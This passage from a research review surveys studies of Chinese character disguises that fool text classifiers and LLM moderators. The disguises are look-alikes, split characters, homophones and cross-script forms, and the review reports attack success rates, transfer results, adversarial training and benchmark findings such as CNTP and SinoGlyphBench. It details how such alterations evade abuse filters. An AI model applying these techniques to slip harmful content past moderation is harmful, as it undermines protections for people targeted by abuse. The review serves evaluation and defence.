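‖e‖ is the size of the movement, and g(x′) is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score for the altered text x′. Once a wrong label is far enough ahead, g stops falling, so further changes bring no benefit. The constant c sets the weight given to getting a wrong label relative to keeping the movement small.

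On news titles, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.8 percent to 0 by changing an average of 1.58 characters. On descriptions of financial accounts, which averaged 94 characters, it lowered accuracy from 88.6 percent to 0 with an average of 2.57 changes. In one title, it replaced 女 ("female") with 庾, a celebrity's surname that appeared only in entertainment news in the training data, and BERT reclassified the title from society news to entertainment. The two characters look nothing alike, so a reader would take 庾 for a different word rather than a disguised 女.

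Wang, Pan and colleagues also replaced characters at random as a baseline. Two random replacements changed the label of only 4 percent of titles, and three changed the label of 0.6 percent of account descriptions. Most wrong characters therefore don't change BERT's label, but a few well-chosen ones can. An attacker who uses only look-alikes can't use most of those well-chosen characters.

Ten students labeled 80 percent of the altered account descriptions correctly, compared with 84 percent of unaltered ones. They chose between only two labels, so guessing would have given 50 percent. The test shows that the topic usually remained clear, but it does not show that readers could recover the original characters.

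### Fooling a model the attacker hasn't tested

All these programs use one classifier's outputs or internal calculations to decide how to change the text. A transfer attack then tries the altered text on a different classifier. Wang, Yang and colleagues altered reviews to fool DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and then tested the same reviews on five other models. The table shows how many of the altered reviews each model labeled correctly.

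| Classifier | Unaltered | Altered by Argot | Altered by the immune algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.8% | 75.9% | 68.7% |
| LSTM | 88.5% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| BERT | 95.5% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| RoBERTa | 95.8% | 92.9% | 85.2% |
| ALBERT, a compact version of BERT | 94.5% | 87.2% | 77.0% |

The immune algorithm fooled DistilBERT itself 98.73 percent of the time but lowered the accuracy of the other models by only 11 to 21 points. Much of an attack's success therefore comes from adjusting the text to one particular classifier.

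Transfer can work better between similar models. Wang, Pan and colleagues tried their altered texts on other BERT classifiers whose parameters they hadn't used. Accuracy on news titles fell to 56.9 percent, or to 49.1 percent when the attack targeted a particular wrong label. On account descriptions, the targeted attack lowered accuracy to 14.3 percent. The substitutes didn't have to resemble the originals, so these figures may not apply to look-alikes.

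Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer on a commercial moderation service. They used Argot to alter 300 spam messages, without relying on the service's answers, and the service missed 30 percent of them. They don't report how many of the unaltered messages the service would have missed, so the changes could account for only part of that 30 percent.

### Alterations by internet users

People who disguise their own messages usually can't submit thousands of versions to a classifier first. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) collected 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic messages that internet users had already altered, and tested them on a CNN and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions.

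| Classifier and topic | Ordinary test texts | One altered word | More than three altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, abuse | 88% | 48.8% | 45.8% |
| CNN, pornography | 90% | 49.6% | 39.8% |
| BiLSTM, abuse | 86% | 35.0% | 32.8% |
| BiLSTM, pornography | 87% | 47.7% | 47.3% |

Altering one word brought accuracy below 50 percent, and further changes usually made little difference. Someone writing an abusive message probably knows which word will trigger a filter, so they don't need a program to rank the words.

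The columns aren't fully comparable. Half of the texts in the ordinary dataset were harmless, while all the altered messages were harmful. Existing filters may also have missed the altered messages that were still online.

Li, Du and colleagues sorted over 98 percent of the alterations into six kinds: inserted characters, pinyin, splitting, traditional forms, look-alikes and similar sounds. They don't give the accuracy for each kind. The result is good evidence that disguises fool older classifiers in practice, but it is limited evidence about look-alikes or splitting in particular.

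### Training on altered texts

Developers can add altered texts to a classifier's training data, a method known as adversarial training. It helped in all three studies that tried it:

| Study | Attack on BERT | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Cai and Qi | Look-alikes | 43.2% | 30.5% |
| Liu, Cai and Qi | Look-alikes, with similarity limit | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | CMAttack | 63.7% | 46.5% |
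| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Immune algorithm | 97.1% | 61.4% |

The last result required only 500 altered reviews. Training on them also lowered Argot's success rate from 96.2 to 51.8 percent, although the classifier hadn't seen Argot's texts. In the CMAttack study, BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews also rose from 93.7 to 95.0 percent. Retraining made the classifiers harder to fool but didn't make them safe. An attacker can run the search again on the retrained model, and all four rates after training were measured this way.

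### How much of this is due to shape?

The highest success rates come from programs that mix several kinds of change. For look-alikes alone, the best rates are 80.1 percent against a CNN and 43 to 60 percent against BERT and RoBERTa. For splitting alone, WordChange has the clearest result, a fall of 31.36 points on an LSTM. Neither WordChange nor Argot reports a success rate for splitting alone against a pretrained model.

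The same attack can have very different success rates in different studies. The combined attack from *Expanding Scope* fooled BERT on 96.0 percent of shopping reviews in the original study, where it changed 41 percent of the characters. When Wang, Liu and colleagues ran it on shopping reviews, it succeeded 59.1 percent of the time and changed 17.5 percent of the characters. The number of changes probably explains much of the gap, though the datasets and settings may also differ. Comparing the original 96.0 percent with CMAttack's 63.7 percent from another paper would make the weaker attack look stronger.

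Text quality is also hard to compare. Wang, Yang and colleagues use two automatic measures instead of human readers. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the original and altered texts, and perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case GPT-2, predicts a text. Both can give misleading results for disguised text. Replacing "terrible" with "mediocre" keeps a sentence fluent but changes its meaning. A language model also assigns 睛美 a low probability even if a reader immediately recognizes it as 精美. In their tests, the only attack with more fluent results than theirs used a language model to choose substitutes.

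Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, come closer to isolating the effect of shape, although they worked with English. They trained a network to recognize pictures of 4,378 symbols in different fonts, sizes and rotations, then used it to find look-alikes for the 52 uppercase and lowercase letters. Three volunteers removed the unconvincing ones, leaving 697 substitutes. The program replaced letters at random, without ranking words or consulting the classifier, so a search for the most damaging replacements couldn't inflate the results. Accuracy still fell sharply, and the drop grew as the program replaced more letters.

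That result doesn't apply directly to Chinese because the English classifier represented every unfamiliar symbol as a list of zeros, so a look-alike only erased a letter. A common Chinese look-alike such as 睛 ("eye") has its own embedding and can push the classifier toward a different meaning.

An ordinary classifier doesn't receive the shapes of characters, so replacing 精 with the unrelated 马 ("horse") might mislead it as effectively as the look-alike 睛 does. The resemblance does let people keep reading. A fair test of look-alikes would replace the same characters in the same texts twice, once with look-alikes and once with unrelated characters of similar frequency. If both versions fooled the classifier equally often, the resemblance wouldn't explain why the classifier fails.

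## How do large language models judge harmful text written with altered characters?

Developers have to train a classifier on labeled texts before it can flag abuse, but a large language model needs only a prompt, a written instruction that defines harmful text and asks whether a given text is harmful. The model's training text also contains far more Chinese than any collection of labeled reviews, so it might recognize more disguises. Two studies tested this with texts altered without consulting the models' answers, rather than with a search program such as Argot. Their results therefore show how models handle fixed disguises, not ones tuned to mislead them.

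### Nine models in 2025

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called CNTP from 2,533 harmful and 2,696 harmless sentences in an earlier collection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked the words that made each harmful sentence harmful, and annotators judged 98.6 percent of its selections correct. A program then altered only those words, in eight ways. The researchers tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-turbo. They asked each model to answer 1 if a sentence was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and to quote any harmful words.

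The table shows the detection rate, the share of harmful sentences that a model marked as harmful, averaged over the nine models.

| Harmful sentences | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86% | 81% |
| Traditional forms | 90% | 81% |
| Look-alikes | 69% | 56% |
| Splitting | 69% | 54% |
| Same sound | 51% | 38% |

With a Chinese prompt, look-alikes and splitting each lowered detection by about 17 percentage points. Detection was lowest for DeepSeek-V3, at 60 percent for look-alikes and 56 percent for split text, and highest for Qwen-turbo, at 86 and 83 percent. In one case, look-alikes disguised a mocking word for a conceited man, and GPT-4o took the sentence as praise for a clear speaker.

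The losses were larger with an English prompt, at 25 points for look-alikes and 26 for splitting. The effect was clearest in GPT-4o, whose detection rate on unaltered sentences was 81 percent with the Chinese prompt and 77 percent with the English one. On look-alikes, it was 67 percent with the Chinese prompt but only 38 percent with the English one. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), an earlier test with homophones and emoji, also got better results from Chinese instructions on every model. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better when the prompt and the text are in the same language, but this doesn't explain why the prompt's language matters so much more for altered text.

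Traditional forms didn't lower average detection. With the Chinese prompt, seven of the nine models did better on them than on the unaltered sentences, and GPT-4o's rate rose by 12 points. The program altered only the harmful words, so a few traditional characters in a simplified sentence may have made those words stand out. But the average gain disappeared with the English prompt, so this can't be the whole explanation.

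### How the wording of the prompt affects detection

The main prompt instructed models to answer 0 if a sentence was unclear in meaning and contained no insult. A model that can't interpret a split word is therefore following its instructions when it marks the sentence as harmless. That answer still fails to detect the abuse, but it doesn't mean the model misjudged text it could interpret.

Yang and colleagues also compared the main prompt with a shorter version and a more detailed one. These are the detection rates for two of the models with Chinese prompts:

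| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, look-alikes | GPT-4o-mini, traditional forms | Qwen-turbo, look-alikes | Qwen-turbo, traditional forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 62% | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| Short | 52% | 81% | 47% | 54% |
| Detailed | 35% | 69% | 58% | 78% |

For Qwen-turbo, switching to the short prompt lowered detection of look-alikes by 39 points, more than twice the average loss from the look-alikes themselves. Detection of traditional forms fell just as sharply, although the model had no trouble with them under the main prompt. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the model applying a stricter standard for calling something harmful, rather than reading the characters less well. The detailed prompt may have raised the standard through its examples, one of which treats as harmless a complaint that someone speaks too aggressively and is "really annoying".

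The researchers take these results as support for their main prompt, since it usually had the highest detection rates. But a model could detect 100 percent of harmful text by marking everything as harmful, so the false alarm rate matters too. Without extra help, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of the harmless sentences and GPT-4o-mini flagged 2.7 percent. Yang and colleagues don't give this figure for the other seven models, so it is unclear how much of Qwen-turbo's lead comes from reading the altered text better.

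Every model has a reported F1 score, which should reflect both missed harmful text and false alarms. However, GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.60 doesn't fit its other results. Its detection and false-alarm rates on unaltered sentences would normally give an F1 of about 0.91, and even its average detection rate on altered text would give about 0.8.

### Examples, steps and retraining

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to improve detection. They added ten labeled examples of each kind of change to the prompt, with short explanations. They wrote a longer prompt that took the model through three steps. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini by continuing its training on a small set of new examples. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on split text.

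| Method | Harmful split text detected | False alarms on harmless text | Answers based on a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 59.0% | 2.7% | Not reported |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 4.0% | 73% |
| Three-step prompt | 97.3% | 3.2% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 98.1% | 30.6% | 74% |

For the last column, native speakers checked whether the model had understood the altered words. Judging by the percentages, the samples probably had about 30 answers or fewer, so the figures are rough. They still show that a correct label is weak evidence that the model understood the text. GPT-4o-mini correctly marked one insulting sentence as harmful but misread two of its characters. It read 犭侯, a split form of 猴 ("monkey"), as 狗 ("dog"), and it took a split character from the word for "discrimination" to be part of an insult.

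A model may have learned from the ten examples that odd pairs of components tend to appear in abuse, which would raise detection without teaching it to put characters back together. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern. Examples raised its detection of split text from 56 to 82 percent, but the checkers found misreadings in 70 percent of the answers they examined.

Fine-tuning led to many more false flags. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 500 are harmful and use split characters and the rest are harmless. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o-mini with the main prompt would catch 295 of the harmful posts and wrongly flag about 260 harmless ones. The fine-tuned version would catch 491 but wrongly flag about 2,900. Only one in seven of the posts it flagged would be harmful, compared with slightly more than half with the main prompt.

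Training on more examples didn't solve the problem. The false-alarm rate was 32.8 percent with 20 examples and 31.3 percent with 40. Yang and colleagues don't mention any harmless texts among the examples. If there were none, the model could reduce its training error just by answering "harmful" more often. The model probably also learned little about characters, given the training settings. Ten examples fit into one batch, and training went through them three times, so the model's parameters changed only about three times.

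The best results came from the three-step prompt, which instructed the model to look for signs of hostility, restore any disguised words, and then judge the restored sentence. The China Unicom researchers' system also restores a text before classifying it, but here a single model performs every step. The prompt also explained several disguises and gave examples of split characters. If some of those examples also appeared in the test sentences, the 97 percent would overstate how well the method works on unfamiliar splits.

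*ToxiCloakCN* added pinyin to sentences with homophones, which should have made the intended words easier to recover, but every model did worse than with the text alone.

All the false-alarm rates in the table come from unaltered harmless sentences. They don't measure how often models wrongly flag harmless sentences with split characters, such as 这棵木对很精美 ("This tree is exquisite"). A model that has learned to associate splitting with abuse would probably make more mistakes on such sentences.

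### Altering the decisive words, the rest, or both

*SinoGlyphBench*, from September 2026, does test altered harmless text. It covers twelve models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models gave each text one of four labels:

- "Hostile" covers attacks on a social group.
- "Abusive" covers other insults and threats.
- "Benign" covers harmless text, including text that quotes or criticizes an insult.
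- "Context-dependent" covers text that is too unclear to judge.

The 980 source texts come from CNTP and two other collections. One of these, described in *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), contains 500 real RedNote posts that use similar sounds to disguise offensive words, so some of the benchmark's "original" texts were already disguised. The models may have misjudged some of these even before the new changes, which would leave fewer correct decisions that the changes could reverse.

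For each text, annotators marked one to three short passages that decide the label, which the researchers call semantic anchors. Annotators agreed much better on these passages than on the labels. The benchmark then alters the anchors, the surrounding text, or both. If the tree review were one of the texts and the question were whether it is positive, the anchor would be 精美 ("exquisite"):

| What changes | Altered review |
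|---|---|
| Nothing | 这棵树很精美 |
| Decisive words | 这棵树很米青美 |
| Surrounding text | 这棵木对很精美 |
| Both | 这棵木对很米青美 |

This design separates two possible causes of a model's failure. The model may be unable to read the words that matter, or the text's strange appearance may affect its judgment even when those words are intact. CNTP can't separate these causes because it alters only the harmful words.

The comparison would be unfair if the program altered more characters in one part of the text than in the other. The researchers therefore also used a balanced set of 157 texts, in which the anchors and the surrounding text have the same number of replaceable characters. Each text has a split version and a cross-script version. The benchmark doesn't test whole-character look-alikes or traditional forms.

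### Counting the decisions that survive

Every altered text has a matched original, which the same model judges under the same conditions. The main measure is the share of correct decisions that stay correct:

decisions kept = texts judged correctly in both versions / texts judged correctly in the original version

Suppose a model judges ten texts with these results:

| | Altered version correct | Altered version wrong |
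|---|---|---|
| **Original correct** | 4 | 2 |
| **Original wrong** | 1 | 3 |

The model judged six originals correctly and kept four of those decisions (67 percent) on the altered versions. Its accuracy fell only from 60 to 50 percent because it also corrected one of its earlier mistakes, so accuracy alone can greatly understate the effect of a change.

Across 176,916 pairs, the models kept 75.7 percent of their correct decisions, while accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points. Out of every 100 decisions, about 50 were correct on the original text. Twelve of those became wrong after the change, while seven that had been wrong became right, for a net loss of five. Some of these reversals may reflect general instability. The researchers turned off randomness where they could, but they don't report how often a model changed its answer when given the same text twice.

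The models' miss rate on harmful texts rose by 6.1 percentage points after characters were altered, and their false-alarm rate rose by 4.7 points. For texts in the benign category alone, the false-alarm rate rose by 5.6 points. Many of these benign texts mention insults or sensitive groups, so an altered product review would probably cause fewer false alarms. The researchers warn against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm.

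All these pairs come from only 980 texts, an average of about 180 pairs per text. To account for this, the researchers resampled whole texts instead of individual pairs, which gave a range of 74.0 to 77.4 percent for the share of decisions kept. Resampling the models instead gave a wider range, 71.0 to 81.9 percent, because there were only twelve.

### Where the changes do the most damage

| What changes | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
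|---|---|---|
| Decisive words | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Surrounding text | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering the decisive words lowered accuracy more than altering the surrounding text. The number of altered characters explains little of this gap, since adjusting for it in a set of matched comparisons shrank the difference from 2.0 to 1.8 points. Even when only the surrounding text was altered, the models lost more than 18 percent of their correct decisions. The false-alarm rate rose by similar amounts, 5.1 points for the decisive words and 4.8 for the surrounding text, so an odd appearance alone seems enough to make models flag harmless text more often.

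Altering both parts raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. The overall rise of 6.1 points implies that the two smaller changes together added less than 6 points, about half as much. One likely reason is that readable text in one part helps a model work out the altered words in the other.

The models also differed. The next table shows results for six of them when given the balanced texts as ordinary text, with both parts altered and no warning about disguises.

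| Model | Accuracy on originals | Decisions kept, splitting | Decisions kept, cross-script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69% | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 83% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 63% | 63% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66% | 52% | 43% |

Splitting characters had almost no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance, so a language model can handle this kind of change well. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Intern-S1-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, kept 52 percent of its correct decisions on split text, while Intern-S2 Preview, a newer model from the same family with 35 billion parameters, kept 82 percent.

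A model can keep its decision after the characters are altered and still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its decisions than GPT-5.5, but it matched the official labels less often on the original texts, for only about two thirds of them. Across the benchmark, models correctly labeled only 30 percent of the abusive originals, though confusing "abusive" with "hostile" counts as an error even though both labels mean the text is harmful. Human annotators also often disagreed about the labels, so the change in a model's decisions between the original and altered texts is more informative than its accuracy on either.

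### Pictures instead of text

Ten of the models also accept images, so the researchers gave them pictures of the same texts in a standard font. A picture preserves the likeness between 加 ("add") and カロ, which a tokenizer ignores. Averaged over these ten models, the balanced texts gave the following results without a warning:

| Kind of change | Decisions kept, text | Decisions kept, image |
|---|---|---|
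| Splitting | 82.7% | 78.1% |
| Cross-script substitution | 76.1% | 80.7% |

Cross-script forms were harder than character splitting when the models received text, but slightly easier when they received images. This fits the idea that much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar tokens, which images avoid.

Showing split text as an image made it harder for models to judge. The image still shows two separate characters that the model has to combine, and the model can also misread them. A platform that converted every post to an image would therefore improve its results on one disguise but worsen them on split text.

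Font also affected the results, at least for the two Intern models. In tests with both parts altered and extra character examples in the prompt, switching from a sans-serif to a serif font raised the share of decisions the models kept from 61 to 69 percent for split text, but lowered it from 74 to 70 percent for cross-script forms.

### Warning the model

The researchers also warned models that the text might be disguised, listed the usual methods, and said that disguise "itself is not a violation". For text input, the warning raised the average share of decisions kept from 83.6 to 84.6 percent for splitting and from 76.2 to 77.6 percent for cross-script forms. The gains were similarly small for image input.

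The warning helped some models more than others. When both parts of the text were altered, the share of correct decisions that GPT-5.5 kept on cross-script text rose from 67 percent without the warning to 77 percent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 63 to 58 percent.

Adding examples of altered characters to the warning didn't help the Intern models. They kept 67 percent of their decisions on fully altered split text with the basic prompt, 78 percent with the warning, and 72 percent with the warning and examples. Yang and colleagues got large gains from examples, but theirs included harmful sentences with labels, while the ones in *SinoGlyphBench* only showed how a few ordinary characters might look. The earlier gains may therefore have come partly from teaching the model which label to expect.

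Even the basic prompt in *SinoGlyphBench* asked every model to copy the visible text, restore the intended message if possible, explain its meaning and then choose a label. These steps are close to the three-step prompt that worked well in 2025, so the warning had less room to improve the results. A service that asks only for a label might see larger losses.

### Reading, recovery and judgment

Because models wrote out each step, the researchers could look for the first point at which an answer went wrong. For the altered tree review 这棵木对很精美, the possibilities would be:

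- In a reading error, the model copies the text incorrectly, such as by writing 又 instead of 对.
- In a recovery error, it copies 木对 correctly but fails to restore 树.
- In a judgment error, it restores 这棵树很精美 but gives the review the wrong label.

The researchers counted the model's copy as correct if it was at least 85 percent similar to the text the model received, and its restored message as correct if it was at least 70 percent similar to the original. By these standards, 24.8 percent of answers contained a reading error, 12.0 percent a recovery error and 32.8 percent a judgment error. The model was correct at every step in 30.4 percent of answers, and 0.1 percent were invalid.

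Judgment errors were the most common, but many probably have little to do with altered characters, since the models also mislabeled about half of the originals. Others may really be recovery errors. In the sentence where GPT-5.5 left 女也 unchanged instead of restoring 她 ("she"), it also left two other characters split. The rest of the sentence was similar enough to pass the 70 percent test, so the researchers counted the wrong label as a judgment error.

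Changing the thresholds moved many answers from one category to another. With looser thresholds, reading errors fell to 16.7 percent and judgment errors rose to 38.9 percent. With stricter thresholds, reading errors were 33.8 percent and judgment errors were 26.5 percent. The categories help locate where an answer first went visibly wrong, but their exact shares depend on what counts as close enough.

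Models correctly labeled about 45 percent of altered texts, but only 30 percent of answers passed every step, so about a third of the correct labels followed a reading or recovery error. Some of these errors may have involved words that didn't affect the label. Even so, the result resembles Yang and colleagues' finding that models often reach the right verdict after misreading the text.

### Why the two studies don't show a trend

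In 2025, look-alike characters and character splitting each lowered detection by about 17 points with Chinese prompts. In 2026, altered characters raised the share of missed harmful texts by 6.1 points. The two figures measure different things, so the smaller one is not proof of progress, though newer models may well be better.

The 6.1-point average includes texts with their harmful words intact, while CNTP always altered those words. *SinoGlyphBench* also used splits that people had picked for readability, and its prompt required the models to restore the message first, while CNTP's main prompt required only a verdict and the harmful words. No model appears in both studies. CNTP has also been public since 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on some of its sentences. To measure progress, researchers would need to test the old and new models on the same texts with the same prompt.

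Other recent benchmarks don't fill this gap. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists CangjieToxi, a set of 28,080 texts that tests how models handle changes to character components. About half of the texts are harmful, so it could be useful for measuring false alarms as well as misses. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) includes split characters, but it examines how a chatbot responds to a user's disguised message about self-harm, drugs or fraud rather than how it judges a post that someone else wrote.

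### How often do real posts use altered characters?

Neither study shows how common these changes are, because the researchers altered the texts themselves. The best recent figure comes from *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of online discussions of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. The study used a language model to find toxic posts, and the expressions that made them toxic, among 239,880 posts collected from the Chinese platform Weibo.

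The model found 4,013 distinct toxic expressions on Weibo. In about 200 of them (5.03 percent), writers had replaced characters with ones that sound similar, look-alikes or symbols. One example is 辣鸡 (làjī, literally "spicy chicken"), which sounds like 垃圾 (lājī, "garbage"). The researchers don't count look-alikes separately or mention splitting, so the share of expressions altered by shape could be much smaller. Slang and memes made up 26.49 percent. On Reddit, where most of the posts were in English, substitutions made up 0.33 percent of toxic expressions.

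The 5.03 percent is a share of distinct expressions, not of posts. A disguise such as 辣鸡 counts once whether one person or a thousand people wrote it, so the share of posts with altered characters could be higher or lower.

Zhang and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because they don't include disguises their model failed to detect. But Weibo's moderation could have inflated the figures. If it had already removed many posts with undisguised insults, disguised expressions would make up a larger share of what was left. The figures also come from a few gaming communities with their own slang, so they may not apply to Weibo as a whole.
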